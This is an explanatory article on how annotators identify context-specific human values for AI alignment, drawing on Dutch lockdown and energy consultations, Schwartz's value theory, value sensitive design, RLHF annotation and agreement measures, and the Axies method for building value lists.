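# Eliciting Context-Specific Values from Human Annotators for AI Alignment

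## What does it mean to elicit values for an AI system?

Value elicitation means finding out what people care about and recording it in a form others can use, such as a list of aims with a weight on each. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, because a system needs a source for the human values it is meant to act on. That source is often a group of annotators, who read texts or a model's outputs and label, rank or interpret them. Some researchers want annotators to identify values for one setting at a time. For example, annotators would read what stakeholders (anyone affected by the decisions or the system) have written about a town's energy policy and list the values at stake in it.

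A Dutch consultation shows why eliciting values takes work. In the spring of 2020, the Dutch government had to choose which COVID-19 lockdown measures to lift first, and about 30,000 citizens advised it through an online exercise. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) designed the exercise and analysed it in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*. Participants saw eight options, including letting visitors into nursing homes, reopening the hospitality industry and lifting all restrictions in the northern provinces, which had few infections. Each option came with forecasts of extra deaths, lasting injuries, households spared a loss of income, and added pressure on the health system. Participants could not recommend a combination of options that raised that pressure by more than 50 per cent. They then explained their choices in writing.

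Six annotators read a random sample of these explanations until they found no new arguments. In a second round, three annotators counted how many of 600 respondents made each argument. On nursing homes, 77 respondents thought loneliness or dying alone was worse than infection, 58 objected that visits would spread the virus, and 17 called family visits a fundamental right. On the northern provinces, 113 objected that special treatment for one region would undermine solidarity.

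Suppose the ministry had given the reopening plan to a piece of software with the instruction to align it with human values. The plan affects safety, family contact, livelihoods, the right to decide for oneself and solidarity, and the instruction does not specify which of these to prioritise or how much weight to give each. The participants' choices implied that preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 was worth as much as preventing 168 among people over 70, a ratio that anyone who counts all deaths equally would reject. The answer also depends on who is asked. Mouter and colleagues ran the exercise twice, once with a panel chosen to match the Dutch population in age and gender and once with anyone who wanted to join. In the panel, 20 per cent recommended reopening the hospitality industry and 45 per cent advised against it, while in the open version supporters outnumbered opponents.

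*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers on the subject and found that definitions of value alignment were "diverse and often shallow", and that some papers gave none. It adds that guidelines for AI tend to state values in vague terms, so developers have to work out what the words mean for their own problem, and different developers may interpret them differently.

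### General and context-specific values

A value is an abstract aim, such as safety or freedom, that people use to guide and justify choices. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory AI researchers often borrow, describes values as beliefs that are tied to feelings, express goals that move people to act, and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and other people (Schwartz, 2022). Values also hold across situations, which separates them from norms and attitudes. For example, "Open the nursing homes" expresses an attitude to one policy, and the value behind it might be care for the people close to us.

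People also rank their values. A person's value system is this ranking, or a set of numerical weights that serves the same purpose, and a group can have one too. The ranking matters because most decisions require trading off several values. It can also change with context. For example, a person may put freedom above safety in general but reverse the order during a pandemic.

A general value has a definition meant to apply across cultures and situations, and a universal list is a fixed set of such values. A context-specific value applies within one context (a bounded setting of decisions and people) and is defined by that context. An example is landscape preservation in energy policy.

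Somebody has to decide whether a value belongs to a context and also what it means there. Privacy, for example, plainly applies to social media, whereas physical health mostly does not. But privacy can mean being left alone, or it can mean control over who collects, processes and passes on information about oneself, which is the issue on social media. A designer who didn't specify that meaning could build a service that never bothers its users but still sells their data.

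The context-specific approach conflicts slightly with Schwartz's account, in which holding across situations is part of what makes something a value. Schwartz also holds that a value influences action only when it is relevant in the context and important to the person, so a stable value can determine a decision in one setting and have no effect in another. The context-specific approach lets the definition of the value vary as well.

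### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's own list has ten values. He expects to find them in every society because each helps people cope with at least one of three universal demands: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. The table lists the values in the order Schwartz places them around a circle.

| Value | What a person who holds it aims at | Larger group |
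|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society | Conservation |
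| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The last row connects to the first, forming a circle in which tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition further out. Neighbouring values are compatible, so a single act can serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, someone who defies an authority acts on both self-direction and stimulation, but against conformity. The two main oppositions in the circle are between openness to change and conservation, and between self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) and self-transcendence (concern for others). People can still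 pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different times.

The number of values depends on how one divides the circle. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, compare it to the colour wheel, which has no natural borders, and now divide it into 19 values. Universalism becomes three values: concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance. Security splits into personal and societal security, and humility and "face", the protection of one's public image, become separate values. They tested the new version on 6,059 people in ten countries. The data supported distinguishing the 19 values and largely supported their predicted order, although these were convenience samples and nearly two thirds of the participants were university students.

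Measuring narrower values separately can change what a researcher finds. In an earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the stability of society were more likely to think that immigration does harm, but concern for personal safety did not predict this view. A single score for "security" would have combined the two concerns.

AI researchers still build on the 19 values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use a 57-item questionnaire to measure how much each value matters to a person and treat the resulting profile as stable across situations. For each question the person asks a language model, a classifier scores each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, the program multiplies that score by the person's own score for the value, and the two values with the highest products are used to steer the reply.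 This did better than giving the model the whole profile. So a universal list may also need a step that selects the values relevant to each case, although here the definitions stay fixed.

### From opinions to a group's values

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) describes three steps, each with its own question, for deriving a usable set of values from what people do and write.

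1. **Identification:** which values are relevant to this context? The result is a list.
2. **Estimation:** how does each stakeholder prioritise the values on the list? The result is one value system per person.
3. **Aggregation:** how do the individual systems combine into one for the group? The result may also be several systems, if people fall into clusters that no single compromise would represent.

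Much of the technical literature is about estimating and aggregating values. Axies, a 2021 method for identification, has a small group build a list of values for one context with the help of language software.

Identification comes first and limits the later steps, because estimation can only weight values already on the list, and aggregation can only combine those weights. If nobody lists solidarity at the start, for example, it gets no weight, however many people care about it and however fair the averaging is.

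The Dutch consultation came close to this problem. Mouter and colleagues fitted a statistical model to people's choices, with a weight for each of five forecast effects: deaths over 70, deaths under 70, physical injury, mental injury and lost income. Each option also had a constant that absorbed every other reason for liking or disliking it. Solidarity was not one of the five effects, so its contribution to the northern option's unpopularity went into that option's constant. So did a different worry, raised by 122 of the 600 respondents, that nobody could enforce such a rule. Only the written explanations, not the choices, could separate the two. This is a good reason to begin identification from an opinion corpus, a collection of stakeholders' written opinions, instead of from votes.

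Errors at different steps can also look alike. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, who takes part in a consultation on COVID-19 rules and whose inferred value system is far from the group's. The list of values may lack something she cares about, or the system may have misinterpreted what she did or wrote. She may also not accept that she differs from the group, in which case the aggregation needs another look. Since only the gap between the two sets of weights is visible at first, Liscio and colleagues want a software agent to show Amber what it inferred and ask her about it. They also note that, as of 2023, the influence of identification on the later steps was largely unexplored.

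### What annotators do in RLHF

Annotators have a different job in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. They compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from a public dataset. Someone asks whether the model knows who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer. In the usual formula, the probability of that choice depends only on *d*, the preferred answer's score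 minus the other's, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent.

This record doesn't show why the annotator chose as they did. Accuracy, caution and thoroughness would all have led to the same label. Developers may tell annotators to judge by a criterion such as harmlessness, but then the developers have chosen the value in advance. RLHF thus collects judgments of outputs without recording the values behind them, which have to be identified afterward. *Value Imprint* (2024) audited three public datasets by classifying their preferences according to the human values they express, and found that wisdom and knowledge, together with information seeking, dominated.

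Whose values these are has been an open question since RLHF's early use in chat assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves, and they did not claim to have aligned it with human values more broadly.

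### Measuring agreement between annotators

When several people label the same texts, researchers usually report how far they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators read 100 opinions about the lockdown and mark whether each one expresses the value of safety. They agree on 70. If each had tossed a fair coin, both would have marked "yes" a quarter of the time and "no" a quarter of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, because the annotators agreed on 20 more opinions than expected by chance, out of a possible 50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

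*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) points out that "chance" has several definitions. The simplest is the fair coin. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, instead calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label, which matters when a value is rare. If both annotators find safety in only 10 of the 100 opinions, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. They could then agree on 90 opinions and still have a kappa of only 0.44.

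Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups by counting the pairs who agree on each item. Both assume that every text gets exactly one label, which suits opinions badly because a single sentence about lockdown may express both freedom and health. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) offers a version that lets annotators choose several labels for the same text.

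Whether a low kappa indicates a problem depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers, those who supply evidence about some fact, and those who have authority to decide because they represent the population. Agreement is a sensible check when there is a standard to converge on, such as the designers' intentions or a matter of fact, but not when annotators represent a divided population. By that reasoning, people who try to identify the values expressed in a stranger's comment should mostly agree, and if they don't, the comment or the labels may be unclear. People who report their own priorities have no such reason to agree.

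## Why not start from a universal list of values?

A universal list saves a lot of work. A designer who adopts Schwartz's values gets definitions and a questionnaire that psychologists have tested in many countries, and can compare answers across groups. The designer doesn't first have to collect and read thousands of comments about, for example, a town's energy policy. The argument for reading such comments anyway comes from technology design, where researchers were debating lists of values long before developers began to align chat assistants.

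### The dispute in technology design

Value sensitive design is a method for accounting for human values throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed it from the early 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006) define a value as anything a person or group considers important in life, from morning tea to clean air. They focus on values "with ethical import" and list those that computer systems often affect, including human welfare, privacy, freedom from bias, trust, autonomy, informed consent and accountability. They give each a working definition, such as privacy as a person's claim to determine what information about them can reach others.

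Friedman and colleagues call the list a heuristic, "definitely not intended as a complete list". In their procedure, designers identify a system's users and its indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system but don't use it. Patients, for example, are indirect stakeholders in a medical records system that doctors and insurers use. The designers then write down the harms and benefits for each group and work out which values these involve, consulting the list when the answer isn't obvious. But designers may also begin with a value. Friedman's project on cookies, the small files that websites store through a visitor's browser, began with informed consent and then turned to browsers.

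The method also includes the claim that people everywhere hold certain values, although the form varies. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, protect some kinds of privacy through conventions rather than separate rooms. Friedman and colleagues present this as an empirical claim, and they make it only for some values.

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected in 2009 that a ready-made classification shapes what designers notice. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, which takes up their argument, describes the danger as projection, in which designers apply the list's logic to the case in front of them and so see a narrower range of values than the technology affects. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche also thought the list favoured values that human-computer interaction researchers already studied over those that stakeholders held. They wanted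 designers to begin with fieldwork. One of their methods was the photo-elicitation interview, in which the researcher asks participants about photographs they have taken, so that the participants largely decide what to discuss.

Alan Borning, who helped write the list, partly agreed with the critics. In 2012 he and Michael Muller warned that people who believe in universal values sometimes come to see their own group as the keeper of those values and impose them on others. They thought value sensitive design should leave its users free to take their own position on universality. They also wanted any list to be published with a description of who wrote it, in this case Western, upper-middle-class academics. They still thought lists were useful, because a list may help a team with little time for fieldwork overlook less.

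Alina Pommeranz and colleagues, also in 2012, called for designers to elicit "situated values", the values that guide someone in a particular situation. One of their examples was a system that detects when a nursing-home resident has fallen. To protect privacy, the designers showed carers and relatives a virtual model of the room instead of camera images. But they overlooked the moral burden on people who could now check on the resident at any hour, and didn't consider that a resident who values privacy might give some of it up to be safer. When Pommeranz and colleagues compared ways of eliciting values, photo-elicitation interviews gave richer and more situated answers than a Schwartz questionnaire, but still did not reveal how people use their values to decide between options.

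Similar lists now guide work on AI. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* cites a review of 84 AI policy documents that found 11 shared values, such as transparency, fairness, privacy and solidarity. It gives three objections to applying such lists from the top down. First, the documents mostly aim to prevent harm and rarely address the good a technology could do. Second, a list focuses attention on the values it contains, and the field already favours technical and economic aims such as efficiency. Third, designers who work from widely accepted values may neglect the ones that matter to the people their product affects.

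### The argument, step by step

The case for context-specific values, which runs through this dispute and later work on AI, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only some values matter in a given context.
2. The same word can mean different things in different contexts.
3. People's priorities shift between contexts.
4. So a system that acts in one context needs values found in that context.

Some of these claims are much better supported than others, and a person could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

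### Only some values matter in a given context

Hardly anyone disputes this premise, and some of the best evidence for it comes from researchers who use a universal list. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared several alternatives with their own method, which picks the two of a person's Schwartz values most relevant to a question. They wrote 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict, and had a language model answer them for users with 152 different value profiles. A second model rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values. The score was the correlation between the ranking of values in the reply and the ranking in the user's profile, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

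| What the model received | Correlation with the user's profile |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The full profile of 19 values | 0.29 |
| The most relevant values only | 0.37 |

Knowing someone's demographic group did not help. The short selection may have done better than the full profile partly because its prompt also told the model which relevant values the user cared little about. Replies matched the profile less well without that instruction.

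Someone who accepts all of this could still start from a universal list and filter it, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did, but filtering can't add values that the list omits. This experiment couldn't have detected missing values, because the researchers used the same 19 values to steer the replies and to score them.

### What people write when nobody gives them a list

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) directly examined whether universal lists have such gaps. They recruited 767 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each person spent at least six minutes writing about the values that guide their life, and at least another six writing about everything they had done in the past week. Participants also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, rating 57 items by their importance as guiding principles. The survey gives each person a score on each of Schwartz's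 ten original values.

The researchers then looked for words that tended to occur together in the essays. For instance, "God", "church" and "Bible" formed one theme, and "honest", "trust" and "lie" formed another. They found 16 themes in the essays on values and 27 in the essays on behaviour. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it, so someone who used four empathy words in a 100-word essay scored 4 per cent on empathy.

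The essay and survey scores correlated in sensible ways, but weakly, when they should have correlated fairly strongly if both measured the same thing. People who wrote about religion scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction, and people who wrote about honesty scored slightly higher on benevolence. The relationships were so small that the researchers' upper category began at 4 per cent of the variation explained, which is a correlation of 0.2. The work theme, which included the words "hard", "job" and "goal", did not reach even the lower threshold of 1 per cent for any of the ten values.

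Boyd and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with one respondent, "Participant Z", who wrote about treating everyone morally, earning an honest living through hard work and staying positive. Relative to Z's own average, Z's survey scores were 0.88 for self-direction, 0.61 for hedonism, 0.08 for benevolence and −1.72 for power. The researchers saw a coherent outlook in the essay but no particularly strong values in the scores. The scores are slightly more informative than that, because the very low one for power fits an essay that never mentions status or control over others, but nobody could reconstruct the essay from them.

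They concluded that questionnaires are inadequate for describing an individual's values and that people's own words predict their behaviour better. The claim about behaviour needs some caution because participants described both their values and their week in essays, and the researchers scored both by counting words. A person's habits of expression could therefore have strengthened the link. The weak correlations between the essays and the survey are also ambiguous, because participants had six minutes to write what came to mind. Someone who forgets to mention their children may still rate family security as extremely important.

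Later work by Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, including Boyd, found a somewhat closer match. They built a dictionary of words that refer to each of Schwartz's ten values, and its scores correlated with people's own reports for seven of the ten, at between 0.1 and 0.4. Even a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84 per cent of the variation unexplained. But the relationships among the values in the texts did follow Schwartz's circle, so his structure does appear in ordinary writing when researchers look for it.

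These studies give a good reason to read what people write, but a weaker reason to build a separate list of values for each context. Boyd and colleagues asked about the values that guide a person's whole life, so their 16 themes are general values too. Their results count against relying only on a questionnaire, but they do not show that energy policy and lockdowns need separate lists.

### The same word can mean different things

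The word "trust" is a clear example from the design literature. Friedman and colleagues describe trust as a relationship between people, in which we trust others when they could harm us but we believe they won't. They contrast this with the report *Trust in Cyberspace*, which uses "trust" for a system that performs as expected in matters such as security and reliability. An online marketplace with secure, reliable servers could be trustworthy in the report's sense and still be full of sellers who cheat.

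Definitions can also hide a disagreement. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build wind turbines. Some residents oppose them because they would spoil the hills, and others support them because they would cut emissions. Both groups could score highly on the protection of nature in Schwartz's list of 19 values, so the score wouldn't show what they disagree about. A list for this town's energy policy would separate landscape preservation from climate protection. Similarly, *Establishing circularity* (2024) notes that general value questionnaires contain nothing specific to work because they are meant to apply in all areas of life. *Academic research values* (2025) adds that even lists of work values need adapting for scientists. Ambition applies readily to research, but other work values have to change to fit academia's culture and rewards.

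Friedman and colleagues reasonably answer that people find more cultural variation in a value when they describe it more concretely, and less when they describe it more abstractly. On that view, "everyone values privacy" and "privacy differs from place to place" are both true, at different levels of description. A designer can therefore start with the general value and work out its local form.

Their cookie project followed this route. The researchers took informed consent from the literature, including the ethics of research on human subjects, and adapted it to the web as five requirements. The browser had to disclose what a cookie would do, and users had to understand the information, be competent to decide, choose freely, and have a clear opportunity to accept or decline. When the researchers tested their redesigned browser, they found a further requirement, that asking for consent must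 not distract people too much. Users who face constant requests stop reading them and click the same answer each time, so their answers no longer reflect informed choices.

The project began with a general value and still learned something specific to browsers. It needed a test with users to do so, because the point about distraction was missing from the literature on medical and research ethics. So the premise is sound, and it requires designers to define values for each context, but they can keep the general list.

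### Do people's priorities shift between contexts?

This is the most contested of the three premises. The nursing-home resident who gives up some privacy for safety doesn't prove it, because her choices can change while her priorities stay the same. Suppose she always gives privacy a weight of 3 and safety a weight of 2. A fall detector in her bedroom takes away one unit of privacy and adds four units of safety (−3 + 8 = 5), so she accepts it. A camera in the dining room takes away three units of privacy and adds one of safety (−9 + 2 = −7), so she refuses it. Only the amounts of privacy and safety differ between the two decisions, but someone who saw only the first would think she puts safety above privacy.

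If people's weights are stable, an AI system can learn them once and then only has to estimate what is at stake in each new case. But someone has to ask people about them again in every context if the weights themselves change.

*The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* (2025) summarises a disagreement among psychologists about how stable values are. Some hold that values are relatively stable across situations, and others that they are stable only across similar ones. The link between a value and behaviour also seems to be stronger when the person ranks that value highly. Lack of money, lack of time or an institution's rules can lead people to act against values they still hold, so behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether their priorities have changed.

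In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake and colleagues (2024) found that the values people consider more important generally change less over time, and that the most important ones may be as stable as personality traits. These findings provide little evidence about whether someone ranks values differently at work and at home on the same day.

Different settings seem to call for different values. *Perceived Value Similarity With Important Others* (2022) asked about 1,000 young adults in Serbia for their own priorities and those of their family, friends and place of study. Participants saw their families as oriented towards security, benevolence and tradition, their friends towards pleasure and benevolence, and their place of study towards achievement. Their own top values were benevolence, universalism and self-direction. A student may therefore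 feel pressure to put achievement first in a lecture hall, but the study doesn't show whether the student's own priorities change there.

It is plausible that people rank their values differently in different roles, but there is little evidence for it. The findings above concern behaviour, time and other people's values, so they don't show whether this happens. A direct test would have the same people rank the same values as parents, as employees and as citizens, then check whether the rankings differ by more than they would if people answered the same questionnaire twice.

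Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on people's general values being stable. They argue that preferences collected in particular interactions only capture how someone behaves in those interactions, whereas people who ask for advice keep bringing new situations. A profile of general values has the advantage that it can at least be applied to a problem nobody foresaw. Their experiment tested whether replies expressed the values in the profile. The 51 people who rated replies saw the targeted values slightly more in the personalised ones, by 0.19 points on a six-point scale. The experiment did not test whether the profiles predict what people would choose, which they state was not their goal, so it remains an assumption that a profile measured once is the right guide to a person's next dilemma.

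### Does a system need values found in its own context?

Even if all three premises hold, a designer could still start with a universal list, remove the irrelevant values, define the rest for the context and ask people to rank them again. The result would fit the context in almost every way, but it would leave out any value that the original list lacked and nobody thought to add.

The argument for starting from people's opinions therefore depends mostly on whether a universal list covers the values they express. One possible gap is solidarity between regions, which came up in the Dutch lockdown consultation. It falls between Schwartz's benevolence, which is concern for people one is close to, and his universalism, which is concern for everyone. A defender of the list could argue that it belongs under either, but annotators who had read the comments would not need to choose between them.

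However, dropping the list does not guarantee better coverage. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* reports an experiment in which 71 trainee IT professionals looked for the values affected by three products, one real and two fictitious. Instead of a preset list, they used questions drawn from three ethical theories: utilitarianism, which weighs good and bad consequences; virtue ethics, which concerns character; and deontology, which concerns duty. Each theory helped them notice different things, and they found values specific to the products. But they still overrepresented mainstream values and values that concern individuals, and neglected social and environmental issues. People evidently favor some values over others even without a preset list. The participants were future designers, not stakeholders, so the result also supports collecting opinions from a wider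 group.

Local lists also make comparison harder. If one town's list includes "landscape preservation" and another's includes "local character", it is hard to tell which town cares more about its surroundings. Friedman and colleagues give comparison between research teams as one reason for defining values carefully, and Schwartz's survey is popular in large part because it gives researchers a common standard. Annotators could link each local value to a general one afterwards, but that adds another round of interpretation.

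The strength of the argument depends on the system. A ministry deciding on lockdowns, or a town planning its energy supply, faces a known set of decisions and can collect opinions about them, so it has good reason to start from those opinions. A general assistant may be asked about a dying parent and then about a job offer, and nobody can assemble an opinion corpus before each reply, so a universal list is a sensible starting point. The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, since Poole and Jahanbakhsh say their method would work with any sufficiently well-defined set of values, including one elicited from a community. Whether a local list serves people better can partly be tested by experiment, and the Axies paper reports one such test.

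### When a local list would permit harm

A list of values can represent a community accurately and still be a bad guide to action. Suppose most residents of the town object to wind turbines, and annotators correctly rank landscape preservation near the top. The town then buys its electricity from a coal plant 50 kilometres away. The families beside the plant breathe its smoke, but none of them commented on the turbines because nobody asked them to.

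A partial remedy from value sensitive design is to look for indirect stakeholders from the start. Since almost anyone might count as one, Friedman and colleagues suggest prioritizing people whom a system affects strongly and large groups whom it affects somewhat. Annotators could follow the same rule when they assemble an opinion corpus, which would then include the views of the families by the coal plant.

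But having a say doesn't protect an outnumbered group. If most of the people affected are content to place every polluting facility beside one minority's homes, a larger corpus will only record this more accurately. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* reports a related point from critics of value sensitive design, that a method that gathers what stakeholders care about cannot, by itself, tell morally important values from mere preferences. A designer who treats the local list as the final authority has in effect adopted relativism, perhaps unintentionally, which is the view that right and wrong depend on what a group accepts.

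The usual reply is to keep a universal minimum, such as human rights, beneath the local list. This follows the idea in Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* that values concerning well-being, dignity, justice, welfare and human rights have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them. A group that practises slavery does not make it acceptable. These values can still take different forms in different cultures and periods. In the energy case, the town would be free to rank landscape above cheap electricity, or the reverse, but no ranking could justify poisoning the neighbours.

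This differs from Friedman and colleagues' empirical claim that people everywhere hold certain values. Such a finding could not show that slavery is wrong, because a practice may be wrong even where everyone accepts it. Friedman and colleagues themselves warn against deriving what ought to be from what is. A universal minimum needs a moral argument, which surveys can't supply however many countries they cover.

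In one of Friedman and colleagues' own cases, the designers' fixed values gave them a reason to take local values seriously. The software UrbanSim simulates how a city would develop under different plans, so that residents and officials can debate them. Its designers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy in advance, but left open what residents might want from their city, such as environmental sustainability, opportunities for business or walkable neighbourhoods. Walking was hard to include because simulating it takes a much more detailed map than simulating car traffic. But the designers thought that fairness required them not to favour one form of transport, and that democracy required them to answer questions many residents cared about.

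*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* proposes a similar order of work for designers, with the duty-based analysis last. After identifying the values at stake, designers would ask which of them could serve as a principle for everyone. The paper also warns that people can mistake the norms of their surroundings for moral principles. For example, a company might treat growth or innovation as a moral principle.

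Anyone who accepts this reply gives up the claim that a system should take all its values from its context, because at least a few come from outside and can overrule the rest. Somebody also has to choose those values, so Borning and Muller's question about who wrote the list applies to the minimum too. An AI developer who sets the minimum has more power than the annotators or the people whose comments they read.

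However, a minimum rules out some options without ranking the rest. People also have to interpret it, and the rights it protects can conflict. In the Dutch consultation, some respondents defended family visits to nursing homes as a fundamental right, but visitors might bring in a virus that could kill frail residents. A minimum that protected both family life and the right to life would still have left the ministry to decide whether to allow visits.

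## How does a small group build a list of values for one context?

People find it hard to list values in the abstract, even for a subject they know well. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) makes the task easier by having annotators read one stakeholder's comment at a time and identify the value behind it. Three annotators do this separately and then merge their lists. Software chooses the comments and suggests which values to merge, but the annotators decide what goes on the list. The approach resembles grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive their categories from the material they study instead of choosing them beforehand.

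Each value on the finished list has a name, keywords and a defining goal, which is what a person who holds the value wants in this context. For example, one list for the Dutch lockdown contains "mental health". Its keywords include "loneliness" and "stress", and its goal is to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being.

### The two consultations

The opinions that Liscio and colleagues used came from two Dutch consultations held in spring 2020. Both used Participatory Value Evaluation, an online survey in which people see the effects of each policy option and recommend a combination that stays within a limit the government faces, whereas an ordinary opinion poll would let them support every option. The limit in the lockdown consultation was on added pressure on the health system, but it can also be a budget. In an example from Mouter and colleagues, a government has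 20 million euros and is considering four policies that cost 5, 10, 15 and 20 million. A participant could recommend the 20 million policy alone or the 5 million and 15 million ones together, but not the 10 million and 15 million ones together.

The opinion corpus consists of participants' written explanations of their choices. The lockdown consultation ran from 29 April to 6 May 2020 and produced 59,461 usable explanations. One participant who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors wrote that loneliness and isolation were "a bigger killer than Corona".

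The other consultation was about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands that wanted to switch to renewable energy. Earlier projects had met public resistance. According to TU Delft's *The future of energy in Súdwest-Fryslân*, the organisers planned a day in March for residents to discuss scenarios as a foundation for the survey. From 10 April to 3 May, 1,376 residents each divided 100 points among six options, which included having the municipality take the lead, having residents generate their own energy, and leaving the matter to the market (TU Delft, *Energy in Súdwest-Fryslân*). *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente* (Spruit and Mouter, 2020) reports the results. Mouter also worked on the lockdown consultation and co-wrote the 2021 Axies paper.

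The energy corpus has 3,221 opinions. Both corpora average about two opinions per participant, but participants who explained every choice contributed more than those who explained one or none.

Some of the annotators didn't read Dutch, so the researchers machine-translated all the opinions. They also deleted any that contained only punctuation or words such as "the" and "and". *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis (Liscio, 2024), prints the finished lists in full. The keywords include literal translations of Dutch expressions, such as "working black" (undeclared work), "stick behind the door" (a threat that gets people to act) and "delivered to the gods" (at someone's mercy). An annotator who knows no Dutch has to guess what "delivered to the gods" means, and the software may treat it as a comment about religion.

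### How the software compares texts

At two opinions a minute, one person would need almost 500 hours to read the lockdown corpus, so each annotator reads only a small part of it. To select that part, the software needs a measure of how similar two texts are.

Liscio and colleagues use Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a word or sentence into a vector (here, a list of 768 numbers). Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so it runs from 0 to 2.

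An opinion gets its vector directly from the model. For a value *v* with the name *n* and the keywords *k*₁ to *k*ₘ, the software adds up the vectors of the name and all the keywords, then divides by the length of the sum:

M(*v*) = (M(*n*) + M(*k*₁) + … + M(*k*ₘ)) / ‖M(*n*) + M(*k*₁) + … + M(*k*ₘ)‖

The division gives every value a vector of length 1, no matter how many keywords the value has. A name such as "control" or "support" is vague by itself, so the keywords shift the vector towards what the annotator means by the name.

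In a simplified example with two numbers per vector instead of 768, an annotator adds the value "well-being" with the single keyword "loneliness". The model places "well-being" at (0.28, 0.96) and "loneliness" at (1, 0). Their sum is (1.28, 0.96), which has a length of 1.6, and dividing by that length gives the value's vector, (0.8, 0.6). Adding the keyword raises the similarity between the value and a comment about loneliness at (1, 0) from 0.28 to 0.8.

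### How the software chooses the next opinion

The software uses a rule called farthest-first traversal, which picks the opinion least like anything the group has covered so far. It works as follows:

1. Give every opinion a distance of infinity. All opinions are then tied, so the first choice is random.
2. Show the annotator the opinion with the largest distance and remove it from the pile.
3. Let the annotator add a value, change one or move on.
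4. For each remaining opinion *o*, work out its cosine distance to the opinion just shown and to any new value. If one of these is smaller than the distance *d*(*o*) already on record, replace *d*(*o*) with it.
5. Go back to step 2, until the annotator decides to stop.

The recorded distance is the distance to the nearest item already covered. Suppose the annotator from the example has just read "My grandmother is lonely", at (1, 0), and added "well-being", at (0.8, 0.6). Three opinions remain.

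| Opinion | Vector | Distance to the opinion just read | Distance to "well-being" | Recorded distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dying alone is worse than the virus" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| "My café won't survive the summer" | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "The north should follow the same rules" | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.72 |

The comment about the north has the largest recorded distance, so it comes next. Without the new value, the café owner's comment would have come next, at 1.00. It moved down the order because the software counts it as partly covered by "well-being", although the annotator hasn't thought about anyone's livelihood yet. It comes up in the following round, at 0.40. The comment about dying alone comes last because it nearly repeats the first one, and it would come last even if 5,000 people had written it.

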